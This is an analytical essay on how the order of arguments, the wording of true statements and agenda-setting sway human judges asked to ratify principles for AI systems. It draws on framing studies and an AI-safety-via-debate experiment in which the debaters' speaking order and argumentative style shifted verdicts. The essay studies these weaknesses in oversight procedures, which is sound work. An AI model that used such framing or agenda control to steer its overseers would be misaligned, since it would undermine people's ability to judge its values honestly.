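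They also asked about a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is a standard justification for treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in a blog post about the experiment, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, compared with 46% if they had seen Push first. A second pair of cases, about whether bad luck makes someone more blameworthy, enlarged the effect. When both pairs came in the order that favored drawing distinctions, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the reverse order. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

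Someone designing a ratification procedure would worry about a similar effect. These philosophers had all seen the same cases before they answered the question about the doctrine. Schwitzgebel's interpretation is that the order partly influenced many philosophers' judgments about the cases, and that they then chose a principle to fit those judgments. Suppose a proposer illustrates the prognosis principle with one patient who used the news to plan a last year well and another whom the news devastated. The judge's view of the principle might depend on which patient they read about first.

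However, the effect on principles has not replicated well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The 95% interval excludes a shift as large as the original 16 points. Among the other participants, 51% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 58% after seeing it second, which is the opposite of the predicted direction.

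Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new experiment, unlike the old one, left out the cases about luck and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who hadn't heard of the earlier research took part under conditions close to the original, which is too few to settle the matter. Perhaps the effect needs several examples that push the same way. Even in 2012, order didn't affect the philosophers on a third principle, about the difference between acting and failing to act, though it did affect the other participants.

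The effect on judgments about the cases did replicate. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. The rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of people who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24% with Switch first and 45% with Push first. Some participants saw a version in which a lever drops the person through a trapdoor, so nobody touches them. For these participants, the shares were 46% and 70%.

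Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else. They did no better if they specialized in ethics, claimed expertise on these very problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% of the remaining philosophers. The difference between those two shifts could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that expertise helps.

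Encouraging reflection didn't reduce order effects either. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49, but showed order effects of about the same size. Still, a minute and a half is very little time to reflect, and a judge deciding whether an AI system should adopt a value could take days.

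The effect on the cases may also not be path dependence. People who judged Switch first had not yet seen Push, so they had less information than people who judged Switch second. Someone who condemns pushing and then notices that the switch also kills a person may have learned something. The effect on the doctrine avoids this problem because the question came after all the cases, but that effect failed to replicate. Learning is an unlikely explanation for specialists, since they had known these cases for years.

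Horvath and Wiegmann report in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* that other researchers have since confirmed the order effects in moral philosophers. However, Wiegmann and colleagues argued in 2012 that order affects only judgments of acts that people normally accept, and only when an act that people normally reject comes immediately before. The large shift for Switch fits this pattern. The smaller shifts for pushing and for the trapdoor don't quite fit, since the case before them was Switch, which people don't normally reject. If the pattern is roughly right, a principle that most people are inclined to accept would be the easiest to upset, because one repugnant example beforehand could be enough.

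### Speaking order in AI debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (October 2026) reported an experiment on the order of arguments in AI debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters alternated, each giving an opening, an argument and a rebuttal, and the judge could vote only after reading all six speeches.

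Judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. If speaking order caused this gap, it is a primacy effect large enough to change the verdict in many debates.

However, the experiment had only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The 22-point gap could therefore have arisen because the two stories with the true side first were easier. Even if order made no difference, those would be the two easiest stories in one of the six possible assignments. Liu and colleagues give a *p*-value below 0.001, but it accounts only for chance variation among judges, not for the choice of stories. Separating the two explanations would require running each story in both orders.

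Both sides had the same three tasks, and each opened with its own selection of facts from the story. But the side that spoke first gave the judge their first account of the mystery, and the other side spoke last. A strict test of order would present the same words in a different sequence, but these debaters also responded to each other's claims. If both sides wrote at the same time, as Carro and colleagues had them do, neither could answer the other's latest speech, but the judge would still have to read one side first.

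Argumentative style also shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points across the styles tested. The experiment applied each style to both the true and the false side, so this advantage did not come from arguing the correct side.

The mysteries in this experiment had factual answers, but judges found them hard to solve. Averaged over the two speaking orders, they were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two suspects. The arguments gave them so little reason to prefer one side that a small influence could change the verdict. Value questions may be similar in this way.

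### Why the direction differs

The experiments' results differ partly because people gave their answers at different times. Qiao and Lagnado found recency only when people judged each piece of evidence separately, while Liu and colleagues' judges voted only at the end and seemed to favor the first speaker. Timing can't explain all the differences, because the Polish participants showed recency even when they gave only a final rating.

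An early argument can also make a later one more striking by contrast, as in the belief-adjustment model, and this gives the last argument an advantage. Another explanation is that people tend to remember recent material better. In a mock trial study by Costabile and Klein, incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it appeared late than when it appeared early, and jurors' recollection of the evidence seemed to account for part of the effect.

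But an early argument can shape how people interpret later ones. In experiments by Charman and colleagues, people who had already seen DNA evidence of guilt judged a suspect's alibi differently. This favors primacy if judges interpret later arguments to fit their first impression. For example, a judge may see patients' distress as a reason to say nothing if she hears about it first, but as a reason to break the news gently if she has already heard that patients need the truth to plan their remaining time. Query theory, a psychological account of how people form preferences, also predicts primacy, because the first considerations that come to mind interfere with later ones.

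The trolley experiments involve another process, because people judge a series of cases and may want their answers to be consistent. They find it hard to approve of the switch after they have condemned pushing. This can look like primacy, since the first judgment influences the second, but we can't necessarily infer from it which of two arguments about a single case will have more influence.

Small changes in format can also affect whether order matters. Bergus and colleagues gave family physicians the same information about a patient in different orders and found that their diagnoses gave more weight to what came later. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham later repeated the task, presenting the information in other ways, and found no order effect. They suggested that the results might differ partly because Bergus and colleagues had asked for an initial judgment.

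A designer therefore can't correct for order by giving the weaker side the last word. Going last would help that side with judges who update as they read, but could hurt it with judges who settle on an interpretation early, and the same debate may have both kinds of judge.

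## How the wording of true statements changes verdicts

Even when the order of the arguments is fixed, a speaker still has to choose the words. Here are two accurate versions of the prognosis principle:

- *An AI adviser keeps an unwelcome prognosis from a patient who has asked not to know, and from nobody else.*
- *An AI adviser gives a patient an unwelcome prognosis, without waiting for a request, unless the patient has asked not to know.*

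Under both versions, patients hear their prognosis unless they have asked not to know. But the version with "keeps" emphasizes the patient's control over silence and presents openness as normal, while the version with "gives" emphasizes the patient who has expressed no preference and receives news they did not seek. If a judge would endorse one version and reject the other, the difference in verdict is a framing effect, because it comes from describing the same facts in different words.

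Two descriptions state the same facts if neither could be true while the other was false. "Three in ten patients feel severe distress" and "seven in ten patients do not feel severe distress" pass this test. Adding "and most of them recover within a month" to the first description introduces a new fact, so a judge who then changes their verdict may be responding to that fact rather than to the wording.

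### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students in Canada and the United States to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same options, described by the number of deaths. In the first option, 400 people would die for certain. In the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

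On average 200 people survive under every option, so a 50-point gap is remarkable. Tversky and Kahneman explain it by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less. The word "saved" prompts people to start from 600 deaths, and "die" prompts them to start from none. Suppose the value of saving *n* lives is the square root of *n*. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option looks better. If the value of losing *n* lives is minus the square root of *n*, losing 400 for certain is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

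The two wordings may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. On those readings, the certain program is better under the first wording than under the second, so both groups may have chosen sensibly.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, object more generally that a listener may learn something from a speaker's choice between two sentences, even if the sentences are logically equivalent. They propose a stricter standard, information equivalence, which two wordings meet only if the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no information relevant to the decision.

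For example, a medical treatment can be described as having "an 80% survival rate" or "a 20% mortality rate" within five years. People are more willing to accept it when they read about survival. Suppose doctors mention survival rather than mortality 70% of the time when a treatment is better than the alternatives, but only 40% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a patient who starts at even odds should think it 64% likely that the treatment is better after hearing about survival, and 33% likely after hearing about mortality. In this case, patients should respond to the wording because it is evidence about the treatment.

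People draw inferences from a speaker's choice of words. Leong (2017) describes findings that listeners are more likely to think a cup was full earlier if the speaker calls it half empty, and that speakers tend to choose their words this way. Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence that wording conveys information in this way when the frames describe a single proportion, such as a survival rate, but consider its role in gambles like the disease problem less clear. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, also connect framing effects with incomplete preferences. If someone has no settled ranking of two options, choosing differently under different wordings doesn't contradict any preference they had.

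An AI speaker could keep its choice of wording from conveying information by choosing between equivalent sentences at random. A judge who knew this would have no reason to read anything into the wording. But judges are used to people who choose their words for a reason, so they may still read meaning into a random choice.

### How large the effect is on moral judgments

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (95% interval 0.44 to 0.57). If opinion is close to evenly split, an effect of that size would produce roughly 60% support under one wording and 40% under the other.

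That average is probably too high, because journals are less likely to publish small experiments that find little. McDonald and colleagues found fewer of these experiments than expected, and a suspicious cluster of results that only just reached statistical significance. A standard correction that fills in the apparently missing results reduced the average to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28. An effect of that size would still turn an even split into about 54% to 46%, enough to reverse a majority vote on a contested principle.

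The results also varied widely, and about 80% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Based on the estimate of this variation before the correction, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly fall anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1. The average effect, whether 0.22 or 0.50, is therefore a poor predictor of how much the wording of one particular principle would matter.

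Of the 243 measured effects, nearly half came from the original disease problem, and all but 36 of the rest came from variations on it. The average effect was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios. It was 0.43 for scenarios in which no lives were at stake, but there were only 25 such results. The evidence that framing affects moral judgment is strong, and a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts its solid record with the many failed replications of priming, the supposed influence of barely noticeable cues. But most of this evidence is about choosing between a certainty and a gamble with other people's lives, which is a different task from judging the prognosis principle.

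Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also tested framing in the experiment that showed order effects in philosophers. They found no sign that even high academic expertise on the issues reduced framing effects.

### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the meta-analysis, argues that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from anything else. In outline, his argument is:

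1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions aren't justified without support from inference.
2. Where framing can change an intuition, the intuition is unreliable.
3. There are many situations in which framing can change people's moral intuitions.
4. People ought to know that.
5. So in those situations, moral intuitions aren't justified without support from inference.

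The argument is useful for studying values because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If someone would condemn diverting a trolley when the question mentions killing one person, but approve when it mentions saving five, at least one of those judgments is wrong.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too strong. Few beliefs are perfectly reliable, so a framing effect makes an intuition unreliable only if the frame is likely enough to determine what the person believes. The third premise must then be that frames are that likely to determine moral intuitions in many circumstances, and she argues that Sinnott-Armstrong never showed this. He had suggested that a 45% chance of error would be too high. In the published results she collected, significant framing effects changed the share of people giving a particular answer by an average of 20 percentage points.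 She concludes that about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, which may be reliable enough.

However, a 20-point gap gives only the minimum share of judgments that would change, so at most 80% are stable. McDonald and colleagues object to the calculation for a similar reason. Demaree-Cotton's figure is also based mostly on order effects. She counts these as framing effects, and she leaves out the disease problem because it asks people which program they favor, not what is morally right. Only four of her 30 significant effects involved wording, and in each the experimenters replaced a named character with "you". She doubts that these four are framing effects, since people know more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's.

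In one of these comparisons, the wording had opposite effects on two groups. In a story about killing one captive to save the others, 19% of non-philosophers thought the killing was obligatory when the person deciding was "you", and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. An average over equal numbers from the two groups would misleadingly show hardly any effect.

A person may also face several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, at least one would do so 49% of the time. The chance of error would be lower, because a judgment that depends on the wording can still be right under the wording the person heard. Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and replies that nobody had studied how frames combine.

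Most later work suggests that her conclusion was too optimistic. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people under different frames and concluded that the case against some moral judgments was now stronger. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that even small effects on a minority of judgments would be a problem. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that a frame can change how strongly someone holds a view without reversing it. That would matter in a debate because a judge who only weakly endorses the prognosis principle may give it up at the next objection.

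Demaree-Cotton's best remaining point is that framing seems to have less effect on strongly held attitudes, at least outside morality. Hardly any wording would persuade most people to approve of torturing a child. But people wouldn't need a debate to settle that question, and a proposer that understood more than people do would bring them principles they had no strong view on yet.

### Why honest speakers can't avoid framing

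An honest speaker can describe a single proportion in nearly neutral terms by saying that 80% of patients survive and 20% die, although one figure has to come first. A principle is harder to word neutrally. The adviser can "tell", "give", "disclose" or "break" the news, or can "keep it back", "withhold" it or "spare" the patient. Each verb is accurate, and each suggests a different view of what is normal and who is being protected. Adding detail doesn't help, because the speaker then has to decide which details to include.

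Anthropic's rule against misleading people through selective emphasis can't forbid all emphasis, because every speaker has to stress something. The rule has to depend partly on the speaker's purpose, as the definition of honest argument does. But a judge may respond to a speaker's emphasis even when the speaker doesn't want to influence the verdict.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, had language models rewrite about 24,000 decisions while trying to preserve the facts. The decisions came from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between people's roles. Some rewrites stressed a particular value, some made the consequences sound near or distant, and some made the language more vivid. Three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, chose between the options before and after the rewriting. The table shows how often their choices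 changed, as a range across the three models, with plain paraphrases for comparison.

| What the rewriting changed | Choices changed by rewriting | Choices changed by plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Which values it stressed | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| How near the consequences sounded | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| How vivid the language was | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Stressing a value changed the models' choices more often than paraphrasing did, by 15 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. Vivid wording had no more effect than paraphrasing. Hwang and colleagues designed the rewrites to push each model away from its original choice, so the figures don't show how often ordinary wording would do so. Telling the models to judge objectively made them change their choices more often. For one model, the overall rate rose from 29% to 51%.

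These results don't directly show how people would decide. The only people involved were three researchers who rated the quality of the rewrites, including whether they preserved the facts. Nobody measured whether the rewrites changed people's choices.

Some rewrites also changed more than the wording. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that might end civilization. In the rewritten version, this becomes "the one action that will prevent it", although nothing in the original rules out other ways to prevent the disaster. This example received the highest possible quality score. In another, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea", which is a different claim about the post. Some choices may therefore have changed in response to new information. If an AI system can add a fact while trying only to change the emphasis, and another AI system can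 approve the result, a judge can't assume that two versions of a principle are equivalent just because a proposer presents them that way.

### Do opposing frames cancel out?

Debate is one possible remedy, because each side supplies its own frame. Political scientists have tested a similar idea, usually with frames that stress different considerations instead of restating the same fact. Their experiments are therefore a good comparison for the arguments in a debate, but a weaker one for pairs like "saved" and "die".

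Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people about government spending on the poor and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Support for the rally rose when the question mentioned only free speech and fell when it mentioned only the risk of violence. When people heard both considerations, the framing effects largely cancelled out and people's answers matched their underlying values more closely, which would be the ideal result for a ratification procedure.

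Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, found that the effect of competing frames depends on how closely matched they are in strength. They first had people rate how persuasive various frames were, then tested combinations of them on opinions about a rally and about limits on urban growth. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other. When a strong frame was paired with a weak one, the strong one had more influence, and repeating the weak one did little to help. "Strong" here means only that people found the frame persuasive. In the prognosis debate, a description of one devastated patient might sway people more than a remark about public trust in advisers, even if trust mattered more.

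In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages canceled each other out when people received them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, though people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. Competing messages in a debate are therefore more likely to cancel out if a judge reads it in one sitting than over several sessions.

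Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) is the most relevant evidence on equivalent wordings. It used the disease problem, among others, and found that framing effects shrank or disappeared when people also saw the opposite wording. This suggests showing a judge both versions of the prognosis principle. But these experiments compare group averages, which can miss changes when people shift in opposite directions.

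AI debaters of equal skill wouldn't necessarily have equally strong frames, because one side may have better material to work with. Argumentative style also shifted verdicts in the detective-story debates, so a side could gain votes through presentation alone. Debaters compete through their arguments, but the judge votes on a single sentence that the proposer usually writes. If that sentence says "keeps", a debater can point out that "gives" would be just as accurate, but the judge still has to answer the question with "keeps" in it.

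## How the first considerations and the division of a question steer the result

Someone also has to choose which consideration the judge hears first, which ones the judge never hears, and whether to split the question into smaller ones. The first consideration can prompt judges to add thoughts of their own. When a debater mentions patients' distress, the judge may remember a relative who took bad news hard. That memory then counts against the prognosis principle, although neither debater supplied it.

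### Query theory

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed query theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). They suggest that people who have to put a value on something often have no stored answer and work one out as follows:

1. The person breaks the problem into questions, or queries, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why would I rather have the money?"
2. They answer the queries one at a time by searching their memory.
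3. Answering the first query makes it harder to remember answers to the second, which memory researchers call output interference.
4. The person's situation affects which query comes first, so people in different situations remember different things and arrive at different values.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on the endowment effect. People who have just received a coffee mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as other people require to choose cash over a mug. The usual explanation is that losses feel larger than gains. According to query theory, the gap arises because owners first ask themselves why they should keep the mug, while the others first ask why they should take the money.

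Mug owners and non-owners listed different thoughts, and those thoughts predicted the prices they set. Johnson and colleagues then reversed the order, so that owners began with reasons to give the mug up and non-owners began with reasons to have it, and the endowment effect disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar price gap among people who didn't own a mug.

If judging the prognosis principle works like pricing the mug, a judge who starts with what patients could do with their remaining time will think of wills and last visits, and will then think of fewer patients whom the news harmed. But nobody argued with the people who priced the mugs, whereas in a debate the opponent supplies reasons for the other side. The judge doesn't have to remember those reasons, so interference should matter less. It would still affect whatever the judge has to supply, such as how badly the people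 they know would take the news.

### How an emerging verdict changes the arguments

The first consideration may also change how strong the later ones seem. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave students a fictional lawsuit. An investor named Smith posts a negative message about a software company, Quest, on an online bulletin board. Quest's share price collapses, the company goes bankrupt, and it sues Smith for libel. Each side makes one argument on each of six points, including whether Smith acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

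Before reading about the lawsuit, the students rated the same points in unrelated settings, on a scale from −5 to 5. They rated the points again after giving a verdict. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. At the start, average support for Quest's positions was 0.37 among students who later sided with Quest and −0.20 among those who later sided with Smith. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap had grown from about 0.6 points to 3.0.

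Students' views on all six points moved toward their verdicts. Whether Smith was spiteful has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, but students who accepted one of Quest's claims now tended to accept the others too. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, only 2 were reliably positive before the case, compared with 20 afterwards. Although the students split almost evenly on the verdict, three-quarters rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

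These changes are called coherence shifts because the ratings come to fit together. In Holyoak and Simon's explanation, an argument makes a verdict more attractive, and the emerging verdict makes the arguments on its side look stronger, until one set of arguments seems convincing and the other weak.

The shift seems to happen before people decide, rather than as a justification they invent afterwards. Holyoak and Simon told half of the 48 students to wait for another judge's ruling, so these students first gave only a preliminary leaning. Their ratings had already moved by then and hardly changed afterwards. Some of these students may have privately made up their minds, though, and the analysis left out six others who switched sides between their leaning and their verdict.

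In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed one fact. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism of companies, and the other half that he had a history of harming and libeling them. With the bad history, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% with the good one. Smith's past is evidence about his motive, so it could reasonably affect the verdict, but it also affected students' views on the other points. Beforehand, average support for Quest on these points was about the same in both groups (−0.27 and 0.01). Afterwards, it was 0.93 with the bad history and −0.71 with the good one. Students who read the bad history were more likely to think that Smith's message was unfounded and that it had caused the bankruptcy. Their views on free speech and the newspaper comparison moved in the same direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

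Holyoak and Simon varied the order of the two sides' arguments across students to balance out any order effect, so they didn't measure one. Their results suggest how one could arise. If hearing about self-determination first gives a judge a slight leaning toward the prognosis principle, that leaning could make the later point about distress look weaker. The judge would then sincerely report that distress was a minor concern. Hearing about distress first could lead the same judge to the opposite view, held just as sincerely.

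### Constructed preferences

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while deciding instead of already having it. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, looked for coherence shifts in such preferences and tested how long the shifts last. They asked 28 students to choose between two imaginary jobs. One had a short commute and a private office but a lower salary and little vacation, and the other had the reverse. The students rated the importance of commute, office, salary and vacation from 0 to 8 before seeing the offers, right after choosing, and a week later. They also rated how desirable they found particular features, such as working in a cubicle.

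Right after the choice, the average importance of the factors against the chosen job had fallen from 5.7 to 4.57, while the average for those in its favor had risen from 5.7 to 5.9. The desirability ratings also shifted toward the chosen job, but a week later they were close to their original levels. In a second experiment, 82 students each made two choices between jobs. For three of the four groups of choosers, the desirability ratings returned to about their original level within 15 minutes.

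The importance ratings recovered less completely. The gap in rated importance between features that favored the chosen job and features that counted against it was zero before the choice, 1.33 points right after it and 0.41 points a week later. With only 28 students, the remaining gap may be due to chance. But these ratings are more relevant to ratification, because how much weight someone gives to salary or vacation is closer to a value than how much they dislike cubicles.

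Simon and colleagues also found that the shifts strengthened the students' existing preferences and did not reverse them. An early consideration is therefore more likely to sway an undecided judge than to overturn a settled view. The researchers expect the effects to last longer when people face unfamiliar choices or keep returning to a decision. A judge asked to ratify a new moral principle might do both, whereas these students had nothing at stake and soon learned that the jobs no longer existed.

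### One counterexample

Considering a single case can also change how strongly people agree with a principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked people online how far they agreed with the principle that, when lives are at stake, one should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many people as possible. Most people agree strongly. Just before answering, some participants judged the Transplant case, in which someone must decide whether to take one person's organs to save five dying patients. Nearly everyone thinks that would be wrong. The other participants saw an unrelated case.

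People who had judged Transplant agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later the difference was 0.59, and the drop between the two sessions could have been due to chance. Only 67 of the 195 participants returned for the second session, but their first ratings had been similar to those of the people who didn't return.

In a second experiment, Horne and colleagues asked some people about the principle only at the later session. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen person who hadn't seen Transplant agreed more with the principle than a randomly chosen person who had. If Transplant had no effect, this chance would be about 50%.

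| When people rated the principle | Rating compared | Chance of higher agreement without Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| At both sessions | First | 82% |
| At both sessions | Second | 80% |
| Only at the second session | Second | 67% |

The case therefore affected people even when nobody asked them about the principle right after it. Giving an early rating may have helped make the change last, but the difference between the two Transplant groups at the second session could be due to chance.

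It's harder to say whether anyone's values changed. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that "whatever means necessary" may not have made everyone think of killing. People who hadn't thought of it learned from Transplant what the principle implied, so it was sensible for them to agree with it less. The experiments also don't test order, because the comparison group never saw the case. They do show that the choice of example can affect agreement with a principle. A proposer who illustrated the same principle with a rescue boat going to five swimmers instead of one would give people no reason to doubt it.

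Participants in Horne and colleagues' study lowered their agreement with a principle right after judging a case in a way that conflicted with it. Horne and colleagues suggest that people with very strong convictions, especially ones they have expressed publicly, might instead deny that the principle applies to the case. So which belief a person keeps may depend on which one they committed to first.

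### Settling a large question in parts

*A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (List, 2004) studies this problem mathematically. A judge considers linked statements one at a time and has an initial inclination on each, which is the answer they would give if they considered that statement alone. If the judge's earlier answers logically settle the next statement, the judge accepts what follows from them. Otherwise, they follow their inclination. List calls this rule priority to the past.

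A large question about the prognosis principle might divide into these statements:

- *p*: Patients are entitled to decide for themselves how to spend the time they have left.
- *If p then q*: If patients are entitled to decide this, an AI adviser should tell a patient an unwelcome prognosis unless the patient has asked not to know.
- *q*: An AI adviser should tell a patient an unwelcome prognosis unless the patient has asked not to know.

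Suppose a judge is inclined to accept *p* and "if *p* then *q*", but to reject *q* because the news would distress patients who never asked for it. The judge can consistently hold any two of these inclinations, but not all three.

| What the judge settles first | What follows | Verdict on the prognosis principle |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" | Must accept *q* | Ratified |
| Accepts "if *p* then *q*" and rejects *q* | Must reject *p* | Rejected |
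| Accepts *p* and rejects *q* | Must reject "if *p* then *q*" | Rejected |

The judge starts with the same inclinations in every row, and each step is logically valid. The judge has to give up their initial view of whichever statement comes last. The three statements can come in six orders, and *q* is last in two of them, so a random order would lead this judge to ratify the principle one time in three. The two rejections also differ in their consequences, because a judge who gives up *p* no longer accepts that patients are entitled to decide how to spend their remaining time, and that could change their verdicts on many other questions.

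List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a statement if and only if the judge's inclinations are inconsistent in a way that affects that statement. A fully consistent judge would be safe, but people can easily miss an inconsistency that appears only when they combine three statements. The working-paper version (List 2002) gives the example of compulsory national service. Someone might agree that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that if so, national service is unjustified. The same person might also agree that national service reduces crime, and that if so, it is justified. Two honest debaters could each offer one of these pairs, and the person will reject national service if they settle the first pair first but accept it if they start with the second.

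Even a consistent judge can show a weaker form of path dependence. Suppose the judge accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but has no inclination either way on *q*. If *q* comes last, they accept it because it follows from what they have already said. If *q* comes first, they leave it open, and the procedure doesn't make them go back to it.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that judges treat their earlier answers as final. List says the rule suits courts that follow precedent and governments that would lose credibility by reversing themselves. A judge alone with a moral question could notice the conflict, go back, and give up whichever statement they were least sure of. That method would give the same result whatever order the statements came in, if the judge's confidence in each one stayed fixed. Coherence shifts are a reason to doubt that confidence stays fixed, because the statements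 the judge has already accepted may seem more certain by the time they find the conflict.

The model may also explain some framing effects. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) suggests that different presentations of a choice produce a framing effect only if they lead the person to consider the relevant statements in a different order. The "keeps" and "gives" versions of the prognosis principle would fit this account if each made a judge think of a different consideration first.

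### Agendas in groups

When several people judge a principle together, path dependence can arise even if each person is consistent. Suppose three judges vote on the same statements.

| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Second judge | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Third judge | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Majority** | **Accepts** | **Accepts** | **Rejects** |

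The majority holds the same inconsistent opinions as the single judge in the earlier example, so the agenda (the list of sub-questions and their order) can determine whether the panel ratifies the principle. List shows that changing the voting rule can't completely remove the problem. Any rule that counts the members equally, decides each statement by the votes on that statement, and always settles every statement will produce the problem for some combination of consistent opinions.

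Charles Plott and Michael Levine studied agendas after their flying club had to choose its fleet of aircraft. A few hundred possible fleets remained, members had strong and conflicting opinions, and the club was going to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had an opportunity to shape the agenda. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) presents a mathematical model of how the grouping of options affects a committee's choice, applies it to a real decision, and reports several series of experiments. The published version, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), concludes that in some circumstances a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

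They didn't know how wide that range of circumstances was. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) notes that the effect was clear in experiments that severely restricted conversation among committee members. People who can talk freely may notice how an agenda is influencing their decision.

A small example shows how an agenda can decide the result. Suppose three judges are choosing between an adviser that tells patients unless they have asked not to know, one that asks patients what they want to know, and one that waits for patients to ask. The first judge ranks them tell, ask, wait. The second ranks them ask, wait, tell. The third ranks them wait, tell, ask, because being asked already suggests to a patient that the news is bad. By two votes to one, tell beats ask, ask beats wait, and wait beats tell. If the panel votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, the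 option left for the second vote always wins.

One person could have the same problem. A judge might have three considerations that rank the options in these three ways. If the judge compares two options at a time and prefers whichever does better on most considerations, the judge's preferences form the same cycle.

The last option wins in this example, but other procedures favor early ones. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* studied committees that voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favored early proposals. Chairs who controlled the sequence arranged it to suit themselves, and the other members punished them only weakly. A single judge has nobody to trade votes with, so this advantage for early proposals applies only to panels.

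### Considerations that nobody mentions

Every debate has to end, so someone has to leave out some relevant considerations. Besides the four considerations about the prognosis principle, a judge might want to know how often prognoses are wrong, or whether anyone will be with the patient when the news arrives. If twelve considerations are relevant and the debate has room for four, there are 495 ways to choose them and 24 ways to order each choice, which makes 11,880 possible debates.

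Two judges may reach different verdicts simply because they heard different arguments. But in a live debate, the first point affects which ones come next, so even a random choice of opening point can change what the judge hears. If the proposer's side opens with self-determination, the reply is likely to be about patients who don't want to plan. If it opens with the family's interests, the reply may be about the patient's privacy, which might otherwise never have come up.

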